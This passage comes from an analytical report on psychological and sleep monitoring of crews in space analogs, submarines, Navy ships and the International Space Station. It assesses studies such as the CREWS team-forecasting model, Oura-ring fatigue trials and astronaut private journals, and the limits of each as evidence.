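The survey also shows that comparing campaigns can establish little. Crews in the low-privacy Campaign 5 rated their life together about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than crews in the sleep-restricted Campaign 4, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 1.24. Losing privacy may matter less than losing sleep, or Campaign 5 may have had more compatible people. Four crews per campaign are too few to tell which explanation is right.

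### Support from home and from the crew

The 2025 study by Bell and colleagues followed 64 people in 15 crews, 13 in HERA and two in SIRIUS. Participants rated the support they felt they received on a scale from 6 to 42 and their stress on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted to know whether support faded during isolation and whether people with less support felt more stress.

Support did fade, but slowly. For 44 of the participants, the study recorded each source separately:

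| Source of support | Average score | Estimated loss per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmates | 34.7 | 1.4 |
| Family, friends and colleagues | 33.4 | 3.4 |
| Organisation running the mission | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| Public | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Individual events may also have affected the ratings. In SIRIUS-21, the crew's ratings of support from the organisation rose around day 80, shortly after mission control fixed the server that the crew used for psychological support.

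Overall support was not related to stress. Crewmate support was related to stress only in the evening, when each additional point of support was associated with 0.42 points less stress (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.58). A typical difference in crewmate support, about seven points, therefore corresponds to roughly three points of stress out of 100, which is too small to identify a person in trouble.

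The morning result was very close to zero. Bell and colleagues suggest the evening rating may simply have been closer in time to the support questionnaire. People who had a bad day may also have judged their crewmates more harshly that evening, in which case stress lowered the support rating rather than support lowering stress.

Bell and colleagues interpret the finding as evidence that crewmates are critical in extended isolation. But crewmates were the only source of support they tested separately against stress, so the study does not show that support from crewmates matters more than support from family. The statistical model also accounted for stable differences between people but not between crews. The 44 people came from ten crews, and crewmates share good and bad days, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

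As SIRIUS-19 went on, crew members felt less supported by their families and more supported by their crewmates. This shift was less evident in SIRIUS-21. However, Supolkina and colleagues found that the SIRIUS-19 crew became less cohesive in its leisure time. Mission control would have formed opposite impressions of that crew from a questionnaire about support and a question about preferred companions.

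### Forecasting who will get along

Noshir Contractor and Leslie DeChurch at Northwestern University have tried to predict problems in crew relationships with a model called CREWS (Crew Recommender for Effective Work in Space). Contractor compares the aim to a weather forecast for teams.

CREWS is an agent-based model, a simulation in which each crew member is represented by an "agent" that follows rules. Antone, Lungeanu and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Modeling of Long-Distance Space Exploration*, explain how to build one:

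1. Researchers describe the crew by attributes such as personality, demographics and existing relationships.
2. They write rules for how each person's opinions and behaviour change. A rule might make two people with similar personalities more likely to seek each other's advice.
3. They use data from real crews to estimate how strongly each factor matters.
4. The program runs the crew forward one step at a time. Each interaction changes the relationships, which then affect the next interaction.
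5. Researchers compare the forecast with what a real crew did.

The output is a changing network that shows who likes whom, who seeks advice from whom, who leads and who makes work harder for whom. The rules include randomness, so two runs with the same crew can end differently. Researchers can replace a crew member or reassign a task in the simulation to see whether the forecast improves.

The data came from a dozen missions in Houston and Moscow between 2016 and 2020, according to *Houston, We Have a Solution* (2025), an article in Kellogg Insight from Northwestern's business school. A companion model, SCALE, deals with how well crew members share an understanding of their tasks.

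#### Press claims and accuracy

In 2019, Northwestern University's *Northwestern Study of Analog Crews in Isolation Reveals Weak Spots* described a plan to predict the problems of a HERA crew that had just begun its mission, and then change "who works with whom, on what, when". Using a new crew makes this the right kind of test, because the model could not have learned that crew's habits. But if researchers change the assignments and the predicted problems never occur, the intervention may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong. To tell which, researchers would need to leave some crews' assignments unchanged.

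Neither press article gives an accuracy figure for the model. Antone and colleagues call their early efforts to build and validate such models "promising".

According to the 2019 announcement, the first eight crews completed tasks successfully between 20% and 60% of the time. The 2025 article adds that crews improved at tasks they had trained for but became worse at creative problem-solving, which could be important for a Mars mission. Both findings describe the crews' performance, not the model's accuracy.

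A useful accuracy figure would compare the model with a simple rule, such as predicting that crew members' opinions of each other will be the same next week as they are today. In a crew of four, each person has an opinion of three others, so there are only 12 opinions to predict at a time. Most may hardly change from week to week, so a model could get nearly all of them right and still miss the one friendship that broke down.

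The researchers also recommend ways to repair relationships. Contractor says that if the model predicts trouble between two people on day 110, the crew might pair them only on tasks that both do well, since shared success tends to improve relations. *Re-pairing to Repair* (Antone, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2021) also presents changing work partners as a way to improve crew relations. The idea is plausible, but the 2025 article mentions no comparison with crews who kept their original partners.

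#### The dashboard

From 2019 to 2024, the Northwestern group worked on turning its results into a dashboard called TEAMSTaR, the Tool for Evaluating and Mitigating Space Team Risk. It lets users build scenarios and see how a change in activities might affect the team over the following days, weeks and months. It tracks five markers:

- Shared understanding of the work
- Willingness to keep working together
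- How leadership moves between people
- How easy people find it to work with each other
- Hindrance, meaning how much people get in each other's way

A crewmate who hinders others by nitpicking may also catch mistakes. The researchers report that a balance between hindrance and easy working relations was the strongest predictor of team performance. An alarm triggered by every complaint about a difficult colleague would therefore flag some good teams.

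The intended user has changed. In 2020, Antone and colleagues envisaged a dashboard that decision makers at space agencies would use to choose crews and follow them after launch. By 2025, Contractor was arguing that the crew should own the tool, because it works better when crews use it to regulate themselves than when outside observers impose it. This is an early conclusion, as the group was still analysing its first tests.

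Early in SIRIUS-21, one crew member had to leave after an accident. The others disagreed about what had happened and split into factions whose leaders worked against each other. A model based on personality and past relationships could not have predicted the accident, though it might indicate which crews would cope badly with a shock.

### A year in CHAPEA

HERA's missions are short compared with a stay on Mars. NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA) keeps four people in a 3D-printed habitat in Houston for 378 days. The first crew left in July 2024. The second entered on 19 October 2025 and left on 31 October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) reports. The second crew's members were Ross Elder, Ellen Ellis, Matthew Montgomery and James Spicer.

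The habitat has 158 square metres of floor space. It has no windows, and the crew could not make real-time calls to family or friends, according to *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026). The crew grew food, went on simulated Mars walks and dealt with equipment failures. Each person had private sleeping quarters, which HERA's fifth and sixth campaigns did not provide.

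NASA's *CHAPEA 2*, a podcast recorded during the mission, calls human research the mission's primary purpose. The agency wants to know how people adapt to daily life on a long mission and what keeps them healthy, productive and connected. These public descriptions are too general to show which signals could have warned of distress. After the first mission, NASA's Suzanne Bell told Texas Standard's *Back on 'Earth'* that it had produced a tremendous amount of data and that the crew had stayed intact. Keeping four people together for a year is an achievement, but it doesn't show that they were happy.

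Crew members have said a little about the strain. When the second crew was released, Ellis described it as "living in captivity of our own free will". A biologist on the first crew said that going to space would now be harder because she knew how it felt to leave her people, according to TAG24's *One year on "Mars"*. Elder told Kluger (2026), in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*, that sending a thumbs-up emoji could add four minutes to a message's delay.

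These remarks are poor evidence of how the crews felt during the missions. Ellis spoke at a NASA event on the day she left the habitat, and the news report of that event does not mention monitoring or privacy. Confidential interviews and questionnaires from the mission would be more informative, but NASA does not appear to have published behavioural results from either crew. Even when it does, two crews will be too few to separate the effects of a year in isolation from the personalities of eight people.

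### What a simulation leaves out

HERA does not reproduce weightlessness, radiation, high carbon dioxide levels or a threat to life. Its crews know that people outside will help in an emergency. Fear may affect sleep, speech and heart rate differently from boredom or overwork, so a detector trained on HERA data could misinterpret data from a frightened astronaut.

HERA volunteers are also free to quit at any time, so a person who finds confinement unbearable can leave before researchers record severe distress. NASA screens out people with disqualifying psychiatric conditions beforehand, and those who remain tend to rate their own well-being highly. In Nasrini's study, crews generally described themselves as happy, healthy and neither lonely nor depressed.

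HERA is a good place to test detectors of sleep loss but a poor one to test detectors of serious distress. Researchers can keep 16 people awake and know exactly which night a detector should flag, but they can't ethically cause depression. If no one becomes seriously distressed, researchers can't calculate a detector's sensitivity to serious distress.

Being able to leave also changes how a crisis develops. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* attributes a crew member's early departure from that mission to an injury. She left on day 32 and could get treatment outside. On the way to Mars, she would have had to stay, and the other five would have had to care for her while arguing about how the accident happened.

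## Submarines: sleep, screening and mental health at sea

Unlike the commander of a Mars mission, a submarine captain can send a sick sailor home, but surfacing to do so reveals the boat's position. It can take up to three weeks to pull a boat off its mission for an evacuation, according to the Navy psychologist Shenbergerhess (2019) in *Dolphin Docs*. Until then, a US crew depends on a single corpsman, a sailor with about a year of medical training, according to Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero (2026) in *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight*.

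Nuclear submarines carry more than a hundred people, far more than any crew in the earlier cases, although some diesel boats carry only about 30. About 90% of US submariners are enlisted sailors, who tend to be younger and less educated than astronauts. They live under military command, so the officer who might notice their distress also controls their work. A typical patrol lasts two to three months.

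Secrecy limits contact with home and makes monitoring harder. Missile submarines restrict outgoing messages on patrol. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, a 2026 review, finds that navies rarely assess crews' psychological state during a mission. They rely on screening beforehand, observation by officers and medical staff, and debriefings afterwards.

### How common are psychiatric problems?

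Psychiatric cases make up 1% to 24% of submariners' recorded health problems, depending largely on what researchers count. The figures below come from reviews by Prucka's group and by Kirk, Mavropalias and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced physical activity during submarine deployment*.

| Submariners | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 2012–2020 | 1,283 medical evacuations | 24.3% were psychiatric, about half of them for suicidal thoughts |
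| Submarine crews, 1968–1973 | Recorded medical conditions | 6.0% were psychiatric |
| Crews on 360 US missile patrols | Conditions that led to sick days | 1.0% were psychiatric |
| 26,014 people leaving the US Navy, 2009–2018 | Diagnoses in the last year of service | 13.4% had a sleep disorder |
| 122 men on one US submarine, submerged for 101 days | Self-reported complaints | 38% had trouble sleeping |

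Evacuations probably exaggerate the psychiatric share of illness, because a corpsman can treat many physical illnesses on board, even most cases of appendicitis. Sick days understate it, because more than 95% of psychiatric problems in the study of 360 patrols never led to one. A program trained on either kind of record would learn mostly from cases too serious to ignore.

The evacuation figures imply about 312 psychiatric evacuations in nine years, or one every ten or eleven days across the whole US force. Navy Times' *Sub leaders discuss progress on integrating women into force* (2015) reported a similar figure, one every 14 days, from the force's senior enlisted leader in the Atlantic. The force had about 20,000 people, so a crew of 120 would lose someone this way about once in five years, or somewhat more often if the 20,000 include staff ashore. Because these evacuations are so rare,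 almost every alarm from a monitoring system would be false.

Young sailors are at higher risk. People aged 21 to 25 accounted for 52.4% of the psychiatric evacuations but only 37.5% of the evacuations for other illnesses. Mental health problems also caused about 30% of "unplanned losses", the Navy's term for people who leave submarine duty early. Shenbergerhess applies the same percentage to all losses, but it more plausibly covers only unplanned ones, since many people leave on schedule.

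### Screening before the first patrol

From 1987 to 2020, the US Navy gave prospective submariners a questionnaire called SUBSCREEN. The Naval Submarine Medical Research Laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, administered and scored it to identify people whose psychological problems or lack of motivation would make them unsuitable for submarine duty.

In its public accounts, the laboratory does not say how accurately SUBSCREEN predicted who would become ill or leave early. One older study found fewer psychiatric hospitalisations among submariners than among surface sailors, which could mean that screening in general works or that submarine crews are slower to send people to hospital. Another study, however, found more mental health conditions on submarines than on surface ships.

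Even an accurate questionnaire could not predict a divorce or a failed qualification two years later. Prucka and colleagues note that many conditions take years to become serious enough to disqualify someone. One sailor who died by suicide during the 360 missile patrols had shown no suicidal tendencies before.

In 2017 submarine leaders concluded that SUBSCREEN was not solving some problems, including early departures. *NSMRL's Homegrown Award Winning NPRHP Team* (Swedlund, 2025) describes its replacement, SUBFIT, which covers personality, coping, resilience and commitment to the organisation. Sailors fill it in on paper, then receive a summary of their results and three personal goals. According to *SUBFOR to Expand Administration of NSMRL's SUBFIT Assessment* (Swedlund, 2025), the Navy introduced SUBFIT at Submarine School in April 2022, began trying it on selected submarines in October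 2024, and planned to test all enlisted submariners by September 2025.

The laboratory says that fewer students now fail to graduate or have to change specialty, but gives no numbers. There is no comparison group, so changes in recruitment or teaching could explain the improvement equally well.

Machine learning has had limited use in this work. *Cognitive and Task Predictors of Naval Submarine School Academic Performance*, a pilot study by Guillory, Brown and colleagues, compared three algorithms for predicting students' academic results. Poor grades can end a submarine career, but they are a different problem from distress at sea.

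### From an 18-hour day to a 24-hour day

US submariners used to live on an 18-hour cycle, typically with six hours on watch and twelve off. If one watch began at midnight, the next began at 6 p.m., the one after that at noon, and the fourth at 6 a.m. The human body clock cannot shift by six hours every day, so people on this schedule work and sleep out of step with it, a state called circadian misalignment.

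*Sleeping under the Ocean*, a 2015 study of a French missile submarine, cites evidence that American submariners' bodies never adjusted to their 18-hour cycle. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* describes a ten-week patrol during which the crew's ratings of their energy and happiness lost their normal daily rhythm.

The US Navy has since moved to a 24-hour cycle, which lets people work and sleep at the same times each day. Prucka and colleagues report that this improved sleep quality, but they do not say by how much and give no result for alertness. The study they cite also found that submariners were angrier and more tired after a mission than before it. UDT's *From fatigue to readiness* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, favours 24-hour schedules and long rest periods but gives no data. The case for the change therefore rests more on what scientists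 know about body clocks than on published measurements from submarines.

Sleep does not always get steadily worse underwater. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* reports that researchers used electrodes to record the sleep of 19 men on days 21 and 51 of a 70-day mission on the French submarine and found no significant change. But comparing two days at sea cannot show whether the men slept as well as they did at home, and a small decline could easily go undetected in a group of 19. A Dutch study of 14 submariners found large differences in sleep between individuals.

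Submarine routines also complicate passive monitoring. Korean submariners took about 2,200 steps a day when deployed and 8,200 when stationed ashore. A detector that used a baseline recorded on land could raise the same alarm for almost the whole crew.

### Sleep trackers on surface warships

The US Navy ran its large trials of wearable sleep trackers on surface ships, whose crews have daylight, open decks and better communications than submariners. The Naval Health Research Center in San Diego runs much of this work. Its researchers cite the collisions of the destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* as examples of accidents that fatigue can contribute to.

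In *Advancing a U.S. navy shipboard infrastructure for sleep monitoring with wearable technology* (2024), Kubala, Roma and colleagues asked 845 sailors in five ship cohorts to wear an Oura Ring and a wristband for 10 to 31 days. Research staff checked in with them daily. On average, sailors wore the ring on 71% of days and the wristband on 59%, but wear rates varied widely between sailors.

Keeping people involved was harder on full deployments. In *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, Markwald, Roma and colleagues gave rings to 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers for deployments of five or eleven months in 2024 and 2025. Only 27% supplied data for more than three-quarters of the available nights, while 34% supplied less than a quarter. Sailors most often cited safety concerns about wearing the ring as the reason. Some nights may also be missing because data wasn't uploaded, since researchers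 received it only when a sailor opened the phone app while connected to Starlink.

The Navy had tried to encourage regular use. It planned to equip 1,600 volunteers with Oura rings for the USS *Gerald R. Ford* Carrier Strike Group's 2025 deployment, according to Military Times' *Starlink, Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025). Sailors could keep the ring if they wore it for more than three-quarters of the deployment, according to The Maritime Executive's *Crew of Futuristic Carrier USS Ford Will Wear Electronic Fatigue Trackers*.

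#### Who saw the data, and what changed

On the nine destroyers, sailors could see their own data in the app, and captains received group summaries every two weeks. Some leaders shared these summaries with the whole crew. Captains also wanted to check on named sailors, for instance to replace a tired helmsman before a difficult manoeuvre. This would have given them access to individual health data.

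Captains said they introduced quiet hours, moved drills and meetings, and added rest periods. One cleared the ship's calendar for two days before and after dangerous transits. Some said the reports mainly confirmed their impression of which departments were struggling. Markwald and colleagues did not compare these ships with ships that received no reports, so it is unclear how much the data improved sleep.

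The trial provides even less evidence about distress. Sailors became more anxious during the deployments and reported worse mental health than before leaving, but the researchers did not report whether ring data could identify the anxious sailors. A tracker would have trouble distinguishing anxiety from ordinary discomfort. In *Factors Impacting Sleep Across Deployment in United States Navy Aviation Personnel*, LaGoy, Cahill and colleagues studied 576 people from aircraft carriers and air squadrons. A quarter said stress seriously disturbed their sleep, but a third said their mattress did. They also slept less in port than at sea, so a baseline recorded just before departure could make poor sleep look normal.

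The research center is now developing a system called CREW with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Hubs on the ship collect data automatically, so sailors do not have to upload it, and captains can see it almost immediately. Sailors can also choose a wristband or armband instead of a ring. Lamkin (2026), in *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day*, reports that researchers demonstrated CREW in May 2026. Markwald and colleagues say that researchers still need to confirm better compliance over several months.

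### No AI test on a submarine

No published study appears to have tested whether AI can detect distress or conflict aboard a submarine. The destroyer trials measured sleep on surface ships, and SUBFIT is a paper questionnaire.

Researchers can collect movement data on a submarine. *Implementation of Research Protocols Assessing Sleep and Circadian Rhythms* (2026) followed 30 submariners, more than 90% of one crew, with actigraphy and a daily diary for 56 days before, during and after a mission. Distress would be harder to study because navies rarely collect the self-reports needed to check a detector's accuracy.

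Like HERA, submarines could nevertheless provide a series of similar crews for training and testing a program, but with about a hundred people in each. Secrecy is an obstacle. *Is Regular Physical Activity Practice During a Submarine Patrol*, a French study, could not give the mission's exact dates. A system would also have to process its data on board, without the satellite link that the destroyers used.

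### Mental health staff in port

The US submarine force has invested more visibly in mental health staff than in detection software. In 2013 it began a pilot programme in Norfolk, Virginia, that assigned mental health professionals to work with submarine crews on the waterfront. By the end of 2016, all seven US submarine ports had a provider attached or dedicated to their squadrons. These clinicians visit boats and get to know the crews, but they do not normally go on patrol.

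The main obstacle to helping submariners is their fear of losing their place in the crew. *Mental Wellness Program Helps Pearl Harbor's Silent Service* (Lee, 2016) quotes a technician who said that sailors avoid help and keep working "until they break and then they have to be removed". The Pearl Harbor programme promised confidentiality unless someone was at risk of harming themselves or others.

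In The Day's *Navy works on rapid response to prevent suicides*, a Navy psychiatrist said that fewer sailors were leaving for mental health reasons after the Norfolk pilot, but the article gives no figures. Evidence from surface ships is more detailed but harder to interpret. In *Mental Health Disorders Impact U.S. Navy Shipboard Personnel, 2016–2020*, Smith, Zouris and MacGregor analysed the records of 101,981 sailors on 160 of these ships. Among sailors who had a mental health visit, those on destroyers, which carry no mental health provider, were 2.57 times as likely to need evacuation as those on aircraft carriers, which do.

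Carriers also differ from destroyers in size, medical facilities and working conditions. Minesweepers had no provider either, yet their monthly rate of mental health visits was 1.7%, the same as on carriers. Visits are also an ambiguous measure, since having a psychologist on board makes it easier to see one.

The Navy has no agreed way to judge these programmes. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Navy Embedded Mental Health*, Lippy (2025) proposes judging them by the share of patients who return to full duty. He puts that share at almost 90% for the Pacific surface force, where he serves as psychologist. Smith and colleagues estimate only 12%, but they count people whose condition had already led to limited duty or evacuation, while Lippy counts everyone his clinicians evaluate and treat. A target for returning people to duty can also do harm. Lippy has seen sailors deteriorate on board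 because a clinician was reluctant to recommend their discharge.

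## The International Space Station: sleep, cognition and private journals

Astronauts on the International Space Station have far more contact with psychologists and family than submariners do. They have a psychological conference every two weeks, a medical conference every week, and regular video calls with family, which one astronaut described as weekly. *Behavioral Issues Associated With Long Duration Space Expeditions* (Stuster, 2010) reports that NASA also arranges private conversations with authors, actors and film-makers. For research projects, astronauts complete questionnaires and cognitive tests before, during and after the flight.

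NASA's operational psychologists consider this support adequate for six-month missions. Among the 45 astronauts on the first 41 expeditions, Dev and colleagues count only one behavioural event that may have affected a mission's objectives. It followed the unexpected death of an astronaut's parent, so nobody needed a sensor to see it coming. (They give the rate as 1.1 such events per astronaut mission, which must be a mistake, since one event among 45 people is about 2%.)

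Flight surgeons' notes from the weekly conferences go into a NASA health database, but the agency does not consistently release the behavioural concerns recorded in them. Much of the public evidence about station crews therefore comes from wristbands, tests and journals.

### Sleep in orbit

NASA schedules 8.5 hours of sleep a night, but astronauts have typically slept about six. The best-known evidence is a 2014 actigraphy study by Laura Barger and colleagues. It collected 4,173 nights of data from 64 Shuttle astronauts, mostly before and after their short flights, and 3,248 nights in orbit from 21 station astronauts, or about 155 each.

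*Sleep, time, and space* (Maki, Fink and Weaver, 2022), a review of fatigue in pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, reports that shuttle crews averaged 5.9 hours of sleep. It also covers a 2016 analysis by Erin Flynn-Evans and colleagues, in which 21 station astronauts averaged 6.1 hours in orbit. Crews slept about two and a half hours a night less than scheduled.

Weightlessness cannot fully explain the short sleep, because the 21 station astronauts slept even less before launch, at 5.9 hours a night. Barger's group found that astronauts slept longer after they came home. As on Navy ships, sleep loss during the mission would look normal against a baseline recorded just before departure.

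Sleep was also short when it mattered most. Astronauts slept less than six hours on 51% of the nights before spacewalks.

#### Sleeping pills

About 78% of Shuttle crew members took a sleeping pill at least once in flight, compared with 27% in the three months before launch. In flight, they took one on 52% of nights. The review *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* reports that they took a second dose on 17% of those nights. Station astronauts took pills less often. Of 16 astronauts, 12 used them at some point, but only 96 of 852 sleep logs (about 11%) mentioned them.

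The pills helped only a little. Live Science's *Sleepless in Space* reports that astronauts said they fell asleep faster with the pills, but researchers found that they slept no longer. The astronauts blamed their poor sleep on heavy workloads, noise and uncomfortable temperatures, which pills do not change.

#### The body clock

Flynn-Evans's group used software to estimate each astronaut's daily temperature rhythm, which follows the body clock. In orbit, 19% of sleep periods were misaligned with this rhythm, compared with 13% before launch. Astronauts slept for 5.4 hours when their sleep was misaligned and 6.4 hours when it was not.

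The astronauts noticed some of the difference, rating their sleep quality at 60 out of 100 when their sleep was out of step with their body clocks and 67 when it was in step. But their alertness ratings did not differ significantly, so a daily question about alertness could easily have failed to reveal the lost hour of sleep. They also recorded about 24 minutes more sleep per night in their diaries than their wristbands measured.

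*Sleep deficiency in spaceflight may correlate with degraded neurobehavioral functions* (Zen and Bhangu, 2022) summarises a study of 24 astronauts that linked sleeping under six hours a night to poorer mental performance and more stress. The direction of causation is uncertain, since a stressful day can also cause a short night.

*How Do Humans Sleep in Space?* (Flynn-Evans, 2023) attributes much of the sleep disruption recorded in earlier studies to the environment and the schedule. The station has since gained private sleeping compartments and more regular timetables. In *Astronaut Sleep Duration Varies by Timing of Scheduled Sleep*, Flynn-Evans, Glaros and Jansen followed 19 crew members between 2019 and 2022 to see whether these changes helped. As their title indicates, how long astronauts slept still depended on when their sleep was scheduled. Mission control writes the schedule, so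 it could predict many nights of poor sleep without sensors.

### What the Cognition tests have shown

Astronauts in orbit also take the Cognition tests used in HERA. Each test records speed and accuracy separately, which could in principle help a doctor tell a tired astronaut, who reacts slowly, from one who has become careless or confused.

In 2024, Dev and other NASA researchers reported on 25 astronauts who took the tests before, during and after six-month missions. The astronauts' performance was generally stable, but early in the flight they were slower on tests of processing speed, visual working memory and sustained attention.

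NASA's Twins Study, which Francine Garrett-Bakelman and colleagues published in 2019, compared an astronaut who spent almost a year on the station with his twin on Earth. The astronaut's cognitive speed and accuracy fell more clearly after landing than during the flight. Data from one astronaut are not enough to separate the effects of a long mission from those of a crowded schedule after it.

The two studies, like the HERA results, don't show that Cognition can identify an impaired astronaut on a particular day. They also can't show how depression or delirium would affect test scores, since no NASA astronaut on the station has reportedly had either.

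An alternative is to predict alertness with mathematical models instead of testing the crew. Researchers tried four such models on 16 people in HERA's sleep-restricted missions. The models captured relative changes in performance across the day and the mission, but Maki and colleagues note that they were less accurate on days after only five hours of sleep, when a flight surgeon would most want a warning.

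### Ten private journals

Wristbands and reaction tests cannot show why an astronaut is angry. Jack Stuster, who used polar records to estimate psychological problems on a Mars mission, asked astronauts to write about their lives instead. He wanted to rank the issues that matter to a crew so that planners would know where to spend money and effort.

Ten astronauts from crews of two or three kept journals for an average of 188 days. NASA asked them to write candidly at least three times a week about whatever mattered most to them, and not only about problems. Together they wrote about 285,000 words in 705 sessions.

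Stuster writes that nearly all of the ten journal keepers exceeded the minimum commitment, but his own figures contradict this for how often they wrote. They averaged about 2.6 sessions a week each, with 705 sessions in total, and one person wrote only 27 times. NASA usually scheduled time for writing but made it optional during busy periods, so the journals may contain the least information about the weeks when crews were under the most pressure.

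#### From diary to data

Stuster divided the text into 4,247 entries, each between a sentence and a paragraph long. He assigned every entry to one of 24 topics, often with a second or third topic as well, and labelled its tone positive, negative or neutral. He then split each journal into four equal periods and calculated a score for each one:

Net positivity = share of positive entries − share of negative entries

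If 40% of the entries in a period are positive and 25% are negative, the score is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Using shares prevents the astronaut with the most entries from dominating the result.

To check the coding, the psychologist Peter Suedfeld independently labelled a sample. He and Stuster agreed on 68% to 80% of labels at first. After Stuster studied the disagreements and corrected his coding, they agreed on 94% of tones and 89% of topics in a new sample. These figures are good, although they include agreement by chance. Agreement between two experts also doesn't show that the tone they labelled matched the writer's mood.

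Stuster argued that the volume of writing made up for the small number of writers, but he sensibly ran no tests of statistical significance.

The journals also provide the evidence for a dip in morale in the third quarter. At least one writer already knew the theory and wondered whether the third-quarter "blues" had arrived. An astronaut who expects a dip may be quicker to notice one or write about it.

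#### Work, the ground and crewmates

Work was the most common topic in the journals, followed by communication with the ground and family, adjustment to life in orbit, and relations within the crew. Many complaints about work concerned time. One astronaut had 30 minutes for a procedure with 55 steps and 21 items to collect, but it took three or four hours. Another, already behind schedule, punched a panel in front of the crew after being unable to photograph a target in time.

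Relations with mission control suffered from what Stuster calls "praise inflation", a custom of thanking ground staff profusely and avoiding criticism of them. Most of the journal writers found it annoying. One found the praise hard to give because they felt the ground had often made life harder. Another felt a stronger urge to snap at people over the radio as the mission went on. The polite radio traffic alone would have given a misleading picture of the relationship, which is a problem for analysing station crews' speech.

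The journals contain little serious conflict. Most disputes were between astronauts, not between Americans and Russians. Some were minor, such as one over a crewmate's decision to switch off the water heater, but others were more serious. One astronaut shouted at a colleague as never before in a professional relationship, then stormed off.

Relations within the group ranked first in an earlier study of nine diaries from French polar and island stations, but fourth in the ISS journals. Stuster suggests that language barriers limited contact, crew members often worked in separate modules, and they tried hard to get along. The French diarists were also station leaders and doctors, whose jobs involved other people's problems.

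A second phase followed crews of six from 2011 to 2016. Dev and colleagues report fewer complaints about menial work, presumably because more people shared it. Popular Science's *What astronaut diaries tell us about the perils of a mission* gives a total of 20 astronauts over 13 years.

### Why they wrote it there

Stuster promised that only he and the writer would see the original journal. The files were password-protected. NASA encrypted them for the monthly transfer to him, then deleted its copy, usually within 15 minutes. He removed identifying details from every published extract. He reports that all ten journals contained personal matters and remarks the writers would not want traced to them.

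Official channels carry more risk. The flight surgeon who hears about a low mood also judges whether the astronaut is fit to fly, and a sharp remark over the radio can damage a reputation. According to Dev and colleagues, Shuttle-era payload specialists, who flew with particular experiments, reported more psychological difficulties than career astronauts. They had faced less demanding selection, but they also rarely flew twice, so they had less to lose by admitting to a problem.

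Silence can also make people feel that they are the only ones struggling. One astronaut could not believe that others had been any less frustrated, and wondered whether they had kept quiet about it.

Several astronauts wrote that the journal helped them let off steam, which was another motive for keeping it. This probably made the entries more negative than the writers' general mood, because people have little reason to vent about a good day. The instruction not to dwell on problems may have had the opposite effect.

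None of this proves that the astronauts hid anything from their doctors. Nobody has published a comparison of the journals with what the same astronauts said in their medical conferences, and the promise of anonymity makes such a comparison difficult. The writers also may not speak for other astronauts, since the National Academies warned in 2001 that it is hard to tell how representative such personal accounts are.

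The journals show how easily trust can break down. One participant discovered that personal emails were less private than managers had suggested, and several entries describe how this affected the participant's morale. In another entry, the writer mentions venting in emails to close friends and treats this as a test of whether anyone was reading them.

A language model could now label the tone of each entry as soon as an astronaut wrote it, whereas Stuster received the text once a month. But these astronauts wrote for a researcher who had promised not to share their journals, and they might write differently if an entry could prompt a call from a flight surgeon.

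### New studies on the station and around the Moon

NASA has collected its Spaceflight Standard Measures from participating station astronauts since 2018. *NASA’s Standard Measures* (2026), a European Space Agency article, describes the French astronaut Sophie Adenot's part in the project. The project combines questionnaires and cognitive tests with blood samples and data on sleep and activity.

Axiom Space's *AstroMentalHealth* project collects more personal material, through questionnaires, interviews and video diaries before, during and after crew members' time on the station. The researchers want to develop personalised support for future crews and ways to diagnose people on Earth remotely. Video could add facial expression and tone of voice, which Stuster's written journals lacked. It is also much harder to anonymise, so astronauts may be less frank on camera.

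#### ARCHeR

NASA designed ARCHeR (Artemis Research for Crew Health and Readiness) for the Artemis missions. It first flew on Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon and landed on 10 April 2026. The astronauts who agreed to take part wore wristbands that recorded their movement and sleep throughout the flight. NASA planned to let both the crew and flight controllers use the data in real time, which makes ARCHeR closer to a working monitoring system than most astronaut studies are.

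Descriptions of the study differ on what the wristbands could measure. The Canadian Space Agency's *Artemis II*, a web page about the mission's research, says they track stress, cognitive performance and teamwork as well as sleep. NASA's *ARCHeR* says the only data from the flight are actigraphy, and that behavioural surveys took place before and after. A wristband that records movement cannot measure teamwork, so NASA's narrower account is more credible.

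The main constraint was that the crew had no time to complete measures in flight, as Bell, Begerowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Characterization Research for Artemis II*. They therefore planned to look for signs of strain in existing cabin audio and video, work schedules and actigraphy. They expected background noise and limited camera storage to cause problems. They would also have no self-reports from the same days to check their conclusions against.

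In June 2026, NASA reported that some of the crew had completed cognitive tests and a simulated docking task after landing, and that initial data collection had ended 45 days after the flight. The agency was still processing the data, and no ARCHeR results appear to have been published since. Researchers will be able to request anonymised records, but removing names will not offer much protection because there are only four possible participants, all of them famous.

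### What six months near Earth cannot show about Mars

NASA's plans for a Mars mission range from 730 to 1,224 days, about four to six and a half times as long as the period the average journal covered. Several of the astronauts who kept journals for Stuster's study found six months too long and thought three to five months would be ideal. One added that a journey to the Moon or Mars would be different, so a sense of purpose might make a longer absence easier.

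In their journals, astronauts wrote about personal calls and emails more than any other kind of outside communication, and most of those entries were positive. But one astronaut called communication both a blessing and a curse, and thought time would pass faster without the wait for replies. Losing live calls would probably hurt most crew members, though perhaps not all.

A Mars crew would also lose the view of Earth. Looking at Earth and photographing it accounted for 40% of the journal entries about leisure, and Stuster credits photography with eliminating boredom for most station crews. Artemis II took its crew much farther from Earth than the station, but for only about ten days, and a radio signal from the Moon reaches Earth in just over a second.

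The support astronauts receive from Earth is the hardest limitation to remove from the station data. Psychologists can step in as soon as an astronaut tells them about a problem, and families can help every day. The station's calm record therefore shows how astronauts who were carefully selected cope when they have this support. A program trained on the data would have no examples from a second year in space, or from a crew without live contact.

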